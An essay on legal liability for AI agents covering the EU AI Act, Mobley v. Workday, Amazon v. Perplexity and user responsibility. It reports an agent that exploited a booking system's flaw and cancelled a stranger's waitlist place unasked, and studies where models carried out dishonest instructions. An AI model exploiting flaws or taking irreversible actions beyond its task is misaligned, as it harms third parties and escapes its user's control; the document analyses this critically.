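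A deployer can also take on the heavier duties that the Act normally places on a system's supplier. This may happen if the supermarket buys a general office assistant and uses it to screen applicants, because that use makes the product high-risk.

The Act's logging rule could help victims as well as regulators, since a log may show whether anyone reviewed a rejection. But six months is a short time to keep evidence of harm that people may discover late. Services Australia learned of the Medicare breach after 83 days, and only because OpenAI told it.

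Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is guidance written specifically for agents, not a law. IMDA published it in January and updated it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework advises deployers to decide in advance which tools an agent may use, how freely it may choose its own steps, and who inside and outside the organisation is responsible for what. It then advises them to introduce the agent gradually and keep monitoring it.

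IMDA accepts that people cannot continuously watch every agent, and recommends requiring human approval at important points, such as before a high-stakes or irreversible action. It also advises deployers to check the reviewers by tracking how often they overrule the agent and how quickly they respond. If the supermarket's reviewers approved 9,000 rejections in ten hours, they spent an average of four seconds on each, and the supermarket would struggle to show that they had read the applications. These checks address the problem the ICO found, that managers rubber-stamped low scores. A court could also use the framework as evidence of what a careful deployer does, even though it is voluntary.

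### The deployer's objection

Deployers can fairly object that they have to answer for something they cannot inspect or correct. The supermarket cannot see the developer's training data and may be unable to retrain the model. Kolt notes that it can be hard to predict whether a general-purpose agent will cope with a specialised job. A vendor may also change the model after the supermarket has tested it.

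The argument for holding the supermarket responsible is that it chose the agent's task, permissions and checks. It let the agent reject people without review, when it could have used the same model only to arrange interviews. The supermarket cannot see inside the model, but employers cannot read their employees' minds either, and vicarious liability has never required them to.

The supermarket can also test the agent without seeing inside it. Suppose it submits 400 pairs of invented applications that differ only in a four-year career break. In 60 pairs, the agent rejects only the applicant with the break, and in five pairs it rejects only the applicant without one. The supermarket would have strong evidence that the agent penalizes career breaks. It could not correct the model, but it could have a person review every application with a career break.

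Tests like this are much less likely to catch rare faults. If an agent makes a mistake once in 10,000 cases, a test of 400 cases has a 96% chance of missing it. A vendor that sees error reports from hundreds of customers is far more likely to notice the pattern. The deployer's objection is therefore reasonable when the harm comes from a rare fault that came with the model, but not when it comes from a permission the deployer didn't need to grant. A dentist with two receptionists cannot be expected to audit a booking agent, but she can require it to ask before it cancels an appointment.

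## Who answers when an agent discriminates?

Neither negligence nor EU product liability would help the rejected applicant much, so she would probably rely on discrimination law. In the United States she could claim that the agent had a disparate impact. The evidence would be records of how the agent treated thousands of other people, which the supermarket and the vendor hold.

### Proving a disparate impact

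Suppose the supermarket is American, and 5,000 men and 5,000 women apply. The screening agent advances 1,500 of the men (30%) and 900 of the women (18%), so the women's rate is 0.6 times the men's. Under a guideline that four federal agencies issued in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of disparate impact. The agent would have had to advance 1,200 women to reach that threshold.

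The guideline is a rule of thumb for enforcement and does not bind courts, which usually also ask whether the gap could be due to chance. With 10,000 applicants, chance is not a plausible explanation. If only 50 men and 50 women had applied, the same rates would mean 15 men and nine women advanced, and picking 24 people at random would produce a gap at least that large about one time in four. Real gaps can also pass the guideline. Rates of 30% and 25% give a ratio of 0.83, which passes, but with 5,000 applicants of each sex that gap would be far too large to be due to chance.

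The guideline covers race, sex and ethnic group, but not age or disability. Applicants' right to sue comes from statutes, so they would keep it even if the agencies withdrew the guideline.

An unequal result does not prove the claim by itself. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California writes that a claimant must show a significant disparate impact on a protected group, identify the specific practice at issue, and show that the practice caused the impact. The supermarket might reply that fewer of the women had worked in a shop before.

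Causation is easier to test with software than with human recruiters. An expert could rerun the same 10,000 applications through the agent with the career breaks removed. If it then advanced 1,250 men and 1,150 women, the breaks would explain most of the gap. But the expert would need the version of the agent that the supermarket used, and the vendor may have replaced it.

### Justification and alternatives

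Once the applicant has proved all this, the supermarket can still win by proving that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. It might say that people with career breaks leave sooner and that training their replacements is expensive. Suppose its records show that 30% of trainees with a career break leave within a year, compared with 29% of the others. That difference would hardly justify a practice that denies hundreds of women an interview. If the figures were 45% and 20%, the defence would be much stronger.

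Even then, the applicant can win by showing that the supermarket refused to adopt a less harmful practice that would serve its needs. The version of the agent used in the second run, which ignores career breaks, could well be such a practice. Both versions advance 2,400 people, so if the people the second version chooses stay about as long, the supermarket has little reason to keep the first.

The supermarket can't fix this by setting a lower threshold for women, because Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against job discrimination, forbids different cutoffs for each sex. It also can't make up for the screening stage by favouring women at interview. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a discriminatory step is unlawful even if the final result is balanced.

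Age claims are easier for employers to defend against. The employer only has to show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, and it doesn't have to adopt a less harmful alternative. Remedies also depend on the type of claim. Under Title VII, someone who proves disparate impact can get lost pay and a court order to change the practice, but must prove intentional discrimination to get damages for distress or punitive damages.

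### *Mobley v. Workday*

An applicant would normally sue the employer. Employment Law Worldview describes suits that treat employers as responsible because they approved and made the hiring decisions. In February 2023, Derek Mobley instead sued Workday, the personnel software company, and named no employer.

Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 and that every employer turned him down. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m. He also applied for a job at Hewlett Packard that, he says, required the same qualifications as the contract work he was already doing there. A single rejection would prove very little, but all the applications went through Workday, so suing the vendor let him treat the rejections as one pattern.

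The federal laws on race, sex, age and disability discrimination define "employer" to include "any agent of" an employer. Mobley argued that Workday was its customers' legal agent. According to Epstein Becker Green, a law firm, Workday replied that it did not perform any of the traditional functions of an employer. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, filed a brief supporting Mobley.

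On 12 July 2024 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let Mobley's disparate-impact claims against Workday go ahead. At that stage a judge assumes the claimant's allegations are true. Judge Lin reasoned that employers can't escape liability by handing a traditional function such as hiring to another company, and that the other company can be liable too. Workday's tools, as Mobley described them, recommend some candidates and reject others, and she distinguished them from a spreadsheet. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40, the program plays no part in deciding whom to hire.

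Lin also asked Workday about a hypothetical vendor that secretly designs its tool to screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college. Employers who use the tool without knowing this have not discriminated intentionally. If the vendor is not their legal agent, nobody is liable for intentional discrimination, even though the vendor intended to discriminate. The example is persuasive, but the gap is narrower than it may appear because applicants could still sue the employers for disparate impact.

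Lin did, however, dismiss Mobley's claim that Workday had discriminated intentionally, since knowing that a tool has a harmful effect is not the same as intending that effect. She also rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency, because the company screens people who have already found a job to apply for.

### The age collective and the 1.1 billion figure

On 16 May 2025, Lin allowed Mobley to invite others to join his age claim (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*). The resulting collective resembles a class action, except that each member has to opt in. It is open to people aged 40 or over who have applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and whom its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend. The employer must also have received that result, or Workday must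 have rejected the person automatically.

One of the tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares an applicant's skills with the job posting and gives a rating from "strong" to "low". A "low" rating could be enough for membership. Members can demand a change to the software without showing that they would have got the job, because having to compete on unequal terms is itself an injury. Those who want damages may have to prove that they were qualified.

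Chang's essay *Algorithm as Agent* (Stanford Law Review, published online September 2026) overstates the collective's size by describing it as covering about 1.1 billion processed applications. The figure is Workday's own count of applications "rejected using Workday", which the company gave as a reason not to notify potential members. Lin called it a rough estimate that ignored the limits on who could join. It counts applications, so one person may appear hundreds of times, and it includes applicants of any age, whether or not the employer used the AI features. By November 2026, just over 15,000 people had joined the collective.

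### The orders of 2026 and Workday's latest objections

Workday next argued that the federal age law doesn't let job applicants, as opposed to employees, sue over disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts, which cover Illinois and Florida among other states, have read the law the same way. Lin disagreed and let the age claim continue on 6 March 2026, according to HR Dive (2026). In July she refused to let Workday appeal the point immediately, as Mealey's reported in *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026). A higher court could therefore still end the age claim after both sides have spent years on it.

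On 22 June Lin also allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Workday wanted its liability to depend on whether its customers were liable. Relying on a 2023 decision of California's highest court, Lin held that a company acting as an employer's legal agent is directly liable for its own conduct. Because Workday allegedly runs the screening from its California headquarters, applicants who live elsewhere may also be able to sue under California law.

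On 14 September the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify a class action. Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* that they allege harm to Black applicants, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. They also cite a Workday witness who said people submitted more than 356 million applications through the company's recruiting software in 2024.

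Workday replied on 10 November, asking Lin to refuse the class action and break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday says that the plaintiffs are challenging three separate features, that two companies built these features and trained them on different data, and that each customer switches them on and configures them itself. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000 people in the collective.

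The objections about proof look stronger than the one about separate products. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained doesn't include it, and declined to give an opinion on causation. Those would be serious gaps in an age claim, although Lin suggested in 2025 that graduation dates could stand in for age when the parties identified members.

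Another of Workday's arguments is weaker. The company points out that members report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and nearly 500 that had not. But people join such a case because employers turned them down, so their accounts will be similar whether or not the feature was on. A better test would compare how often older and younger applicants advanced at each group of employers. If the gap in those rates were much wider where the feature was on, and the employers were otherwise similar, the feature would probably be the cause.

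Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. Nobody has yet proved at trial that Workday's software discriminated or that Workday was its customers' legal agent.

### How can a vendor be under its customers' control?

The statutes don't define "agent", so Chang argues that courts must use its ordinary meaning in agency law, as the Supreme Court required in 1992 for undefined terms of this kind. Under that meaning, a legal agent must be subject to the principal's control. But an employer that buys screening software can't read the vendor's scoring rules or supervise them as they run. If that means the employer has no control, the vendor would be an independent supplier, and the statutes wouldn't apply to it as a legal agent.

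Lin's 2024 order doesn't solve this problem. She asked which function the employers had delegated. She even treated customers' lack of tight control as a reason to hold Workday liable, since suing the customers alone might not make Workday change its tools.

Chang answers that a principal needs a right of control but doesn't have to use it constantly. A client may have no right to dictate a lawyer's professional judgment, yet the lawyer is still the client's legal agent. Similarly, an employer using Workday hands over only the moment-to-moment screening. It can still cancel the contract, switch off or reconfigure a feature, audit the results and overrule individual decisions. Chang calls this arrangement "Functional Control Inversion".

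He distinguishes legal agents from mere suppliers by how far the vendor's output determines who gets rejected. A company that sells a searchable database of candidates is a supplier because it doesn't decide who gets rejected. A vendor whose software rejects people before any recruiter sees them is a legal agent. If the software only makes recommendations, the vendor's status depends on whether recruiters weigh them against other evidence or approve them almost automatically.

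In its November filing, Workday describes itself as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions" the plaintiffs challenge. It told Fortune (2025) that its customers "maintain full control and human oversight of their hiring process". Workday argues that if recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, a court would have to determine job by job whether Workday acted as the employer's agent, which would make a class action impractical.

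This defence can work against Workday, because the more control its customers keep, the more easily it meets the control requirement for a legal agent. But that control also makes it harder to show that the customers delegated a decision to Workday. Evidence that the software decided everything would help the plaintiffs prove delegation but make it harder for them to prove that the customers had control.

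Chang is more convincing about delegation than about control. Any customer can cancel a contract, including a supermarket that buys electricity, so the power to cancel can't be enough to make a supplier a legal agent. The employer's power to reconfigure the screening and overrule its results is better evidence, because it lets the employer direct the work itself.

His test also makes a vendor's status depend on how customers use its product, so the vendor could be a legal agent of one supermarket but only a supplier to a rival whose recruiters read every application. That gives some support to Workday's job-by-job argument, but records of how often recruiters overruled low scores might show a consistent pattern across employers. In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, people's choices closely matched moderately biased advice that they were free to ignore, so a recruiter's formal right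 to disagree is weak evidence of an independent decision.

### From hiring tools to general-purpose agents

The Workday features in the case score and rank applicants and, according to the plaintiffs, reject some of them. They are not general-purpose AI agents. Lin's reasoning may still apply to such agents, because she looked at the function an employer delegates and found nothing in the statutes that treats software differently from a person. An agent that reads applications and emails rejections takes over more of the hiring process than a tool that shows a recruiter a score.

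It would be less clear which company was the legal agent. The vendor in the supermarket example sells a recruiting agent, so it has agreed to help with hiring, while the developer has only supplied a model. Chang argues that the publisher of an open-weight model is not the legal agent of an employer that runs the model itself, because they haven't agreed that one will act for the other. The same argument would probably protect a developer if the supermarket set up the developer's general-purpose agent to screen applicants without telling anyone.

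The comparison with a spreadsheet would be a weaker defence for that developer, because a spreadsheet applies a rule that the employer wrote, whereas the model helps to judge who is suitable. If the developer advertised its agent for recruitment, its position would be much closer to Workday's. The supermarket remains liable as the employer for the disparate impact of its hiring process, whether or not the developer or the vendor is also liable.

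In January 2026, some applicants sued another vendor, Eightfold AI, on grounds that don't depend on agency. They brought the case under the Fair Credit Reporting Act and a similar California law, alleging that Eightfold compiled reports on applicants without their knowledge or consent and ranked the applicants by their "likelihood of success". The federal act doesn't prohibit discrimination, but it lets people see and dispute certain reports that companies compile about them. A win could therefore help rejected applicants find out what information employers received from the software.

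### Separate duties for vendors and deployers

Mobley's case depends on one word in statutes that Congress wrote long before AI agents existed. Newer rules specify what each company must do.

| Rules | Vendor | Deployer | Rejected applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's civil-rights regulations, in force since October 2025 | Answers for its own discrimination if it carries out a traditional function of the employer | Answers for discrimination through software it uses, and keeps data on automated decisions for four years | Can bring a claim against either or both |
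| Colorado's replacement AI law, from 1 January 2027 | Tells deployers about intended uses and known limitations | Gives notice, explains adverse decisions and offers correction of data and human review | Can use these rights, but only the attorney general can enforce the law |
| EU AI Act's rules on hiring, from 2 December 2027 | Checks data for bias, documents the system and designs it for human oversight | Follows the instructions, assigns oversight and monitors the system | Can ask the deployer for an explanation, and must rely on other laws for compensation |

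California's regulations come closest to adopting Lin's view. They define a legal agent as anyone who acts for an employer, directly or indirectly, to perform a traditional employer function, including through an automated system. Chang treats the similarity as evidence that the theory is sound, though it may only show that the regulators had read Lin's order. The regulations also make a company's bias testing, or lack of it, relevant evidence, so the supermarket has a reason to test its own set-up and ask the vendor for its test results.

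Colorado has moved the other way. Its 2024 AI act would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination. In May 2026, before that duty took effect, the state replaced the act with a narrower law based mainly on disclosure. A rejected applicant will be able to learn that software contributed to the decision and ask a person to review it. This could correct an individual mistake but would do little about a pattern of discrimination, because each applicant sees only her own result. Colorado's ordinary discrimination law still applies.

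The EU AI Act gives the vendor the most duties before anyone applies for a job. A tool that performs only a narrow procedural task, such as converting applications to a standard format, may avoid the high-risk rules, but one that profiles applicants can't. Because the duties are divided, each company can comply with its own while the agent still discriminates. For example, an agent that the vendor tested with a threshold of 50 might discriminate when the supermarket sets it at 70.

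EU data protection law can also apply to the company that produces a score. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU's highest court held that a German credit agency itself makes an automated decision when it calculates a person's score, if lenders rely heavily on it. The case was about credit, but the reasoning would fit a vendor whose ratings largely determine who gets an interview. Like Chang's test, the court's test depends on what the customer does with the result.

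### The federal retreat, and what applicants can still do

The EEOC no longer supports claims like Mobley's as it did in 2024. In January 2025 it took down its guidance on how disparate impact applies to hiring software. On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. In December the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money.

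None of this changes Title VII, because Congress wrote disparate-impact liability into the statute in 1991 and a president can't repeal it. An applicant still has to file a charge with the EEOC before suing, but she doesn't need its support to go to court.

Workday has also tried to use *Loper Bright* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to federal agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes. Workday argued that an earlier ruling in favour of older applicants had depended on such deference, but Lin found that it had not. Chang says the claim that Workday is a legal agent doesn't depend on deference either, because it rests on the wording of the statutes and on older court decisions. He seems right, since Lin's 2024 order relied on both and not on the EEOC's guidance.

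The practical loss is greater than the legal one. The EEOC can demand an employer's records before anyone sues, whereas a rejected applicant usually has only a rejection email. She would need figures for all 10,000 applicants to calculate the 0.6 ratio in the supermarket example, and she would probably have to sue to get them. Mobley's lawyers have been working on his case for nearly four years and, according to Workday, still have no data on age.

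An applicant's options also depend on where she lives. A 55-year-old in California can bring a claim under state law as well as the federal age claim that Lin has allowed. In Florida, the federal appeals court's ruling would stop her from bringing the federal claim, even with proof that the agent advanced half as many older people as younger ones.

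## When does the person who gave the instruction answer?

The regional manager in the supermarket example asked the recruiting agent to find reliable people who were likely to stay. An old legal maxim holds that whoever acts through another acts himself, and on that view the person who sets the goal is responsible for what follows. Criminal law already applies this principle to people who use unwitting helpers. For example, a man who gets a four-year-old to carry a phone out of a shop is himself guilty of the theft.

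A user who tells an agent to break into a former partner's email is in the same position. The user wanted the break-in and took steps to get it, so it doesn't matter that the agent worked out the method. The principle is less convincing where the agent, while carrying out the instruction, did something the user didn't want. The manager, for example, wanted dependable staff and did not want to penalise anyone for raising a child.

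### Who entered Amazon's website?

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet. Its built-in agent, the Assistant, can log in to a user's Amazon account, find products and buy them. Amazon told Perplexity before the browser's release that it would not allow this. Perplexity went ahead and, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray, declined to add a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

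To win, Amazon has to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*. Customers had given the Assistant permission to use their accounts, but Amazon had not. On 9 March 2026 a district judge found that Amazon would probably succeed and ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant off Amazon while the case continued.

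The judge relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), another case about a company that used customers' accounts with their consent. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that, under the rule from that case, a platform can shut out such a company even if users have willingly shared their passwords with it. The user's instruction therefore hardly matters under that rule.

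On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, lifted the order. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and the court read "whoever" to mean a person. It called the Assistant "a tool, not a person", and so decided that the user had accessed the computer.

It reached that answer by tracing where the data goes. When a user asks for a product, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return directions for moving around the site. The user's own browser then sends the request to Amazon, and Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. In *Power Ventures*, by contrast, the company's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook.

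The Assistant's limited autonomy also mattered to the court. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* quotes the court's finding that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently", because it needs directions from both the user and Perplexity's servers. The court worried that if Perplexity's access were a crime, someone who asked the Assistant to buy toothpaste might be guilty of helping to commit it.

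The ruling is narrower than the headline version, that users answer for their agents. The court was only predicting who would win on the evidence so far, and it left several matters open:

- whether Amazon could succeed under contract or tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence)
- whether a company accesses a website when its own servers connect to it directly
- whether the answer changes if the company has more control over the agent, or the agent has more autonomy
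- what Amazon can do to the users themselves, since a footnote preserves its right to regulate them through its terms of service.

The data's route is a poor long-term test. Wu (2026) points out in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* that agents are moving from users' computers to the companies' own servers. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for example, has used its own virtual computer since 2025. If Perplexity made the same move, the same customer could give the same instruction and receive the same toothpaste, but a court might decide that Perplexity had entered Amazon's site.

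Wu would ask whose task the agent was carrying out. A company whose agent carries out a user's task would presumptively share that user's right to enter a website. It would lose this protection if it used the visit for its own purposes, such as collecting data for another product. This is a better test than the location of a server, although the website can't see the user's instruction. Wu answers that the website can examine the agent's requests and get the remaining evidence through a lawsuit, but lawsuits are slow and expensive.

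### What the ruling leaves for users

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but the court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law. In it, Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence about its own servers contradicted (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). The August ruling depended heavily on what those servers did, so new evidence about them could change the result.

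Perplexity benefited because the court treated its customers as the ones who had acted. In comments published with McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against those customers. A hacking claim looks weak when they are shopping with their own valid accounts. A contract claim is more plausible. When Amazon blocked Meta's agent, Muse, in September, shoppers saw a notice that an unauthorised agent's access breached conditions "to which our customers have agreed".

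Contract claims can be serious. Ropes & Gray gives the example of hiQ, a company that used automated software to collect public data from LinkedIn. hiQ won an appeal under the CFAA, but a lower court later found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and it accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban. A shop is unlikely to pursue its own customers that way. Wu found nothing in the court record to suggest that Amazon had closed any account over the Assistant. Users could therefore be liable but are unlikely to be pursued, so a rule that makes them answerable may mean that nobody is pursued at all.

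### The fitness class

Andrew, an Australian user who works for a company that sells AI products, asked his AI agent to book him into a popular gym class. He had set up the agent himself with OpenClaw and Anthropic's Claude model, so he chose its permissions as well as its goal. The agent found that it could book classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. It also found that the booking software didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, and it removed a stranger who was first on a waiting list, which moved Andrew from fourth to third.

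Accounts differ on whether he asked about moving up the list before or after the cancellation. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* relays a report by the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, that the cancellation came first. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) puts his request first. Either order fits the agent's message to him, in which it said that it had tested the flaw on the person in first place and that "you've moved from #4 to #3 already".

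Andrew did not ask the agent to cancel anyone's booking on either account. But if the request came first, he bears more of the blame. The security researcher Florian Roth argues that Andrew asked to go to the top of the list when no legitimate feature could put him there. Someone who asks a capable agent to jump a queue has some reason to expect that another person may lose a place.

His ability to foresee the harm depends partly on what he already knew. At first, he might reasonably have expected the agent to use the booking page as any other customer would. Once it got around the limit on advance bookings, he had good reason to think it would exploit other flaws, and a careful user would have stopped it or narrowed its instructions.

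Andrew could have done that with little effort. Graham Barlow, a technology journalist, now adds a line to his own instructions telling agents to use only the options open to an ordinary user and to ask before doing anything irreversible. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government's cyber security agency, responded to the case by advising people to keep agents to low-risk tasks and to review and approve their actions. After the cancellation, Andrew could do much less. He told the agent to reverse it, but the software did check who was joining a waiting list, so the agent couldn't put the stranger back. He then had the agent report the flaw to the software company.

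Andrew was probably a little careless, but he was not a hacker in the usual sense. Laws against hacking generally require that a person intended the access or knew it was unauthorised. A negligence claim would also be hard, because the stranger lost only a place in a queue. The technology lawyer Hayden Delaney told the ABC that the user, the designer of the agent software, the model's developer and the operator of the faulty booking system might all be liable. The booking company seems at least as much at fault as Andrew, since it left out a basic check that would also have stopped a human prankster.

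The case also exposes a weakness in Wu's test. The agent was plainly on Andrew's errand when it removed the stranger, but Andrew had no right to remove anyone, so he had no permission to pass on to the agent's makers. By contrast, a Comet user who has the agent buy toothpaste could buy it herself. Asking whose errand it was helps to decide who entered a website, but is little help in deciding who should answer when the agent does something that neither its user nor its maker wanted.

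### Goals that leave the method unsaid

Some users would rather not know how the agent will reach the goal. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) ran 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants for *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, published in *Nature*. In the main task, people saw a series of die rolls and earned more for reporting higher numbers. Some reported the numbers themselves and others had a machine do it.

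The researchers varied how people instructed the machine to report die rolls. Some people wrote explicit rules, such as which number to report when the die showed a two. Others chose examples for the machine to learn from, or set a dial between accuracy and profit. About 95% of people were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, compared with about 75% when they wrote rules and only 12% to 16% when they set the dial. The pattern held whether people had to delegate or could choose to.

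A person who writes "if it's a two, report a six" has to spell out the lie. Turning a dial towards profit has much the same effect, but it feels more like stating a preference. The money at stake was small and the lies hurt only the researchers who paid, so the percentages are a poor guide to how many managers would break the law. Comparing the ways of giving instructions is more useful, because people facing the same temptation cheated far more when they didn't have to say how.

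In further studies, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a person or a language model. They didn't consistently ask models to cheat more than they asked people to. But the models were far more likely than people to carry out fully dishonest instructions, and specific prohibitions reduced this but usually didn't eliminate it. Those models are now old, and current ones may refuse more often. Still, an employee may refuse or report a manager's improper order, and using an agent instead may remove that check.

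Courts treat deliberate ignorance, or "willful blindness", as equivalent to knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court set two requirements for it. The defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and must take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. The regional manager would probably meet both requirements if they noticed that nobody with a career break had reached an interview in three months, suspected the agent of screening them out, and switched off the explanations in its reports.

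A manager who never wondered whether the agent would use improper methods would not be wilfully blind, but might still be negligent if a reasonable manager would have asked, so a vague instruction shouldn't be an excuse. How much a user should ask depends on how tempting the improper methods are. A user who tells an agent to find a cheap hotel needs to ask few questions, but one who tells it to double sales by Friday, or to get a refund "whatever it takes", should set limits on what it may do, because the obvious ways to succeed include lying.

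The business that designs the agent's controls also has some responsibility. If it offers a setting called "maximise profit" without explaining what the agent will do to achieve it, a user can easily choose that setting without knowing how the agent will act.

### The moral crumple zone

The opposite danger is that the user gets the blame for something they could hardly have prevented. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in a complex automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the moral and legal blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

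The first pedestrian death involving a self-driving car fits the description fairly well. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. Rafaela Vasquez, who was in the driver's seat to take over if necessary, had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

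Vasquez neglected her job, and federal investigators named her inattention as the probable cause. But they also found that Uber's software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, that Uber had disabled the carmaker's emergency braking during automated driving, and that it did too little to check whether its operators were paying attention. People are bad at watching a machine that almost always works, yet Uber relied on Vasquez to do that. Uber also had far more power than she did to make the car safer.

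An approval button can put an agent's user in the same position. Suppose a coding agent asks for permission 300 times a day, and one request in 1,000 is dangerous. The user will see a dangerous request about once every three days. After a few weeks, most people would click "approve" without reading. If the agent then deletes a database, the vendor can produce a record showing that the user approved it.

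That record of approval should carry little weight unless the user had the time and knowledge to judge the request. Most users can't judge an unexplained line of code, so asking them to approve one gives them no real choice. A vendor could make approval meaningful by reserving it for irreversible or high-stakes actions, as IMDA recommends, and describing the likely effect in plain words. A user who carelessly approves "Delete all 4,200 customer records? This cannot be undone" has little ground for complaint.

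### Should liability move as autonomy rises?

In the United Kingdom, the person in the driving seat of an authorised self-driving car is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls this person the "user-in-charge". If the car runs a red light while driving itself, the company that obtained the authorisation has to answer to a regulator. The user-in-charge still has to insure the car and keep it roadworthy, and loses the immunity if they ignore a timely signal from the car to take over.

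Under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays the victim without proof that the driver was at fault. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer, but the victim doesn't have to wait for that dispute to be settled.

*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), by the European think tank Interface working with the Ada Lovelace Institute, proposes something similar for AI agents. It sorts agents into five levels by how broad their tasks are, who decides when and how they act, and how much access they have to the outside world. At levels 1 and 2, where an agent does narrow tasks under close supervision, liability would mostly stay with the user. Liability would begin to move to developers at levels 3 and 4, and they would bear more of it at level 5, where agents act with very little human involvement.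 Interface counts vendors and the makers of supporting software as developers, and would often hold them jointly responsible so that victims don't have to work out which one made the mistake.

The idea is attractive because it ties liability to control and gives vendors a reason to build in approvals and emergency stops. But the boundaries are uncertain. According to Interface's summary, responsibility begins to shift at level 3, yet in a later passage the user of a level 3 agent is still in charge. Interface also acknowledges that researchers don't yet have a good way to measure an agent's autonomy.

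A more basic problem is that autonomy is not a fixed property of a product. The same assistant might ask for approval before sending each email, then reorganise the user's files overnight without asking. Many agents let users switch off approvals, connect new accounts or grant permanent permission for a type of action. OpenClaw users like Andrew choose nearly all of these settings themselves. If a user's liability fell as the agent's autonomy rose, he could reduce it by giving up control.

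Unlike an agent's user, a car's occupant can't upgrade it to a higher level of automation, and a regulator has approved the car to drive itself only in certain conditions. Interface recognises that agents have no such approval and that users might deploy very autonomous agents carelessly if they expected to be "off the hook". It therefore argues that users should keep a duty to take care in choosing and overseeing an agent.

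A better approach would be to ask who chose the agent's level of autonomy for the task that went wrong, and whether that person understood the risk. The table compares this approach with a rule based only on the agent's level of autonomy.

| What happened | Who mainly answers if only the level counts | Who mainly answers if the choice counts |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor sold the agent with no approval step | Vendor or developer | Vendor or developer |
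| The user switched off approvals to save time, despite a clear warning | Vendor or developer | User |
| The agent got around an approval step that the user had left on | Vendor or developer | Vendor or developer |
| The user approved each step but had no means of judging it | User | Vendor or developer |

The rules disagree in the second and fourth rows. A user may have little real control even when the agent's level of autonomy is low, and may have chosen a high level themselves. Courts would need logs of the settings and warnings to apply the better rule, and the parties would dispute how clear a warning was. An employee often has no say over these settings, in which case the employer makes the choice and answers as the deployer.

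### A user's own carelessness

Users can suffer harm from their agents as well as cause harm to others. If a user was partly to blame for her own loss, the law usually reduces her compensation, a rule known as contributory negligence in England and comparative fault in most American states. English courts reduce the damages by whatever share they think fair. In *Froom v Butcher* (1976), a driver who had not worn a seat belt lost a fifth of his damages. The Court of Appeal suggested a reduction of 25% where a belt would have prevented the injury altogether.

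Suppose a freelance designer asks an agent to tidy her computer, and a defect makes it delete a project worth £10,000. She had switched off the deletion warning and kept no backup. If a vendor is liable in negligence and the court puts her share of responsibility at 40%, she recovers £6,000. Her carelessness reduces her damages only if it contributed to the loss. If the defect would have bypassed the warning anyway, switching it off made no difference, and the court could reduce her damages only for the missing backup.

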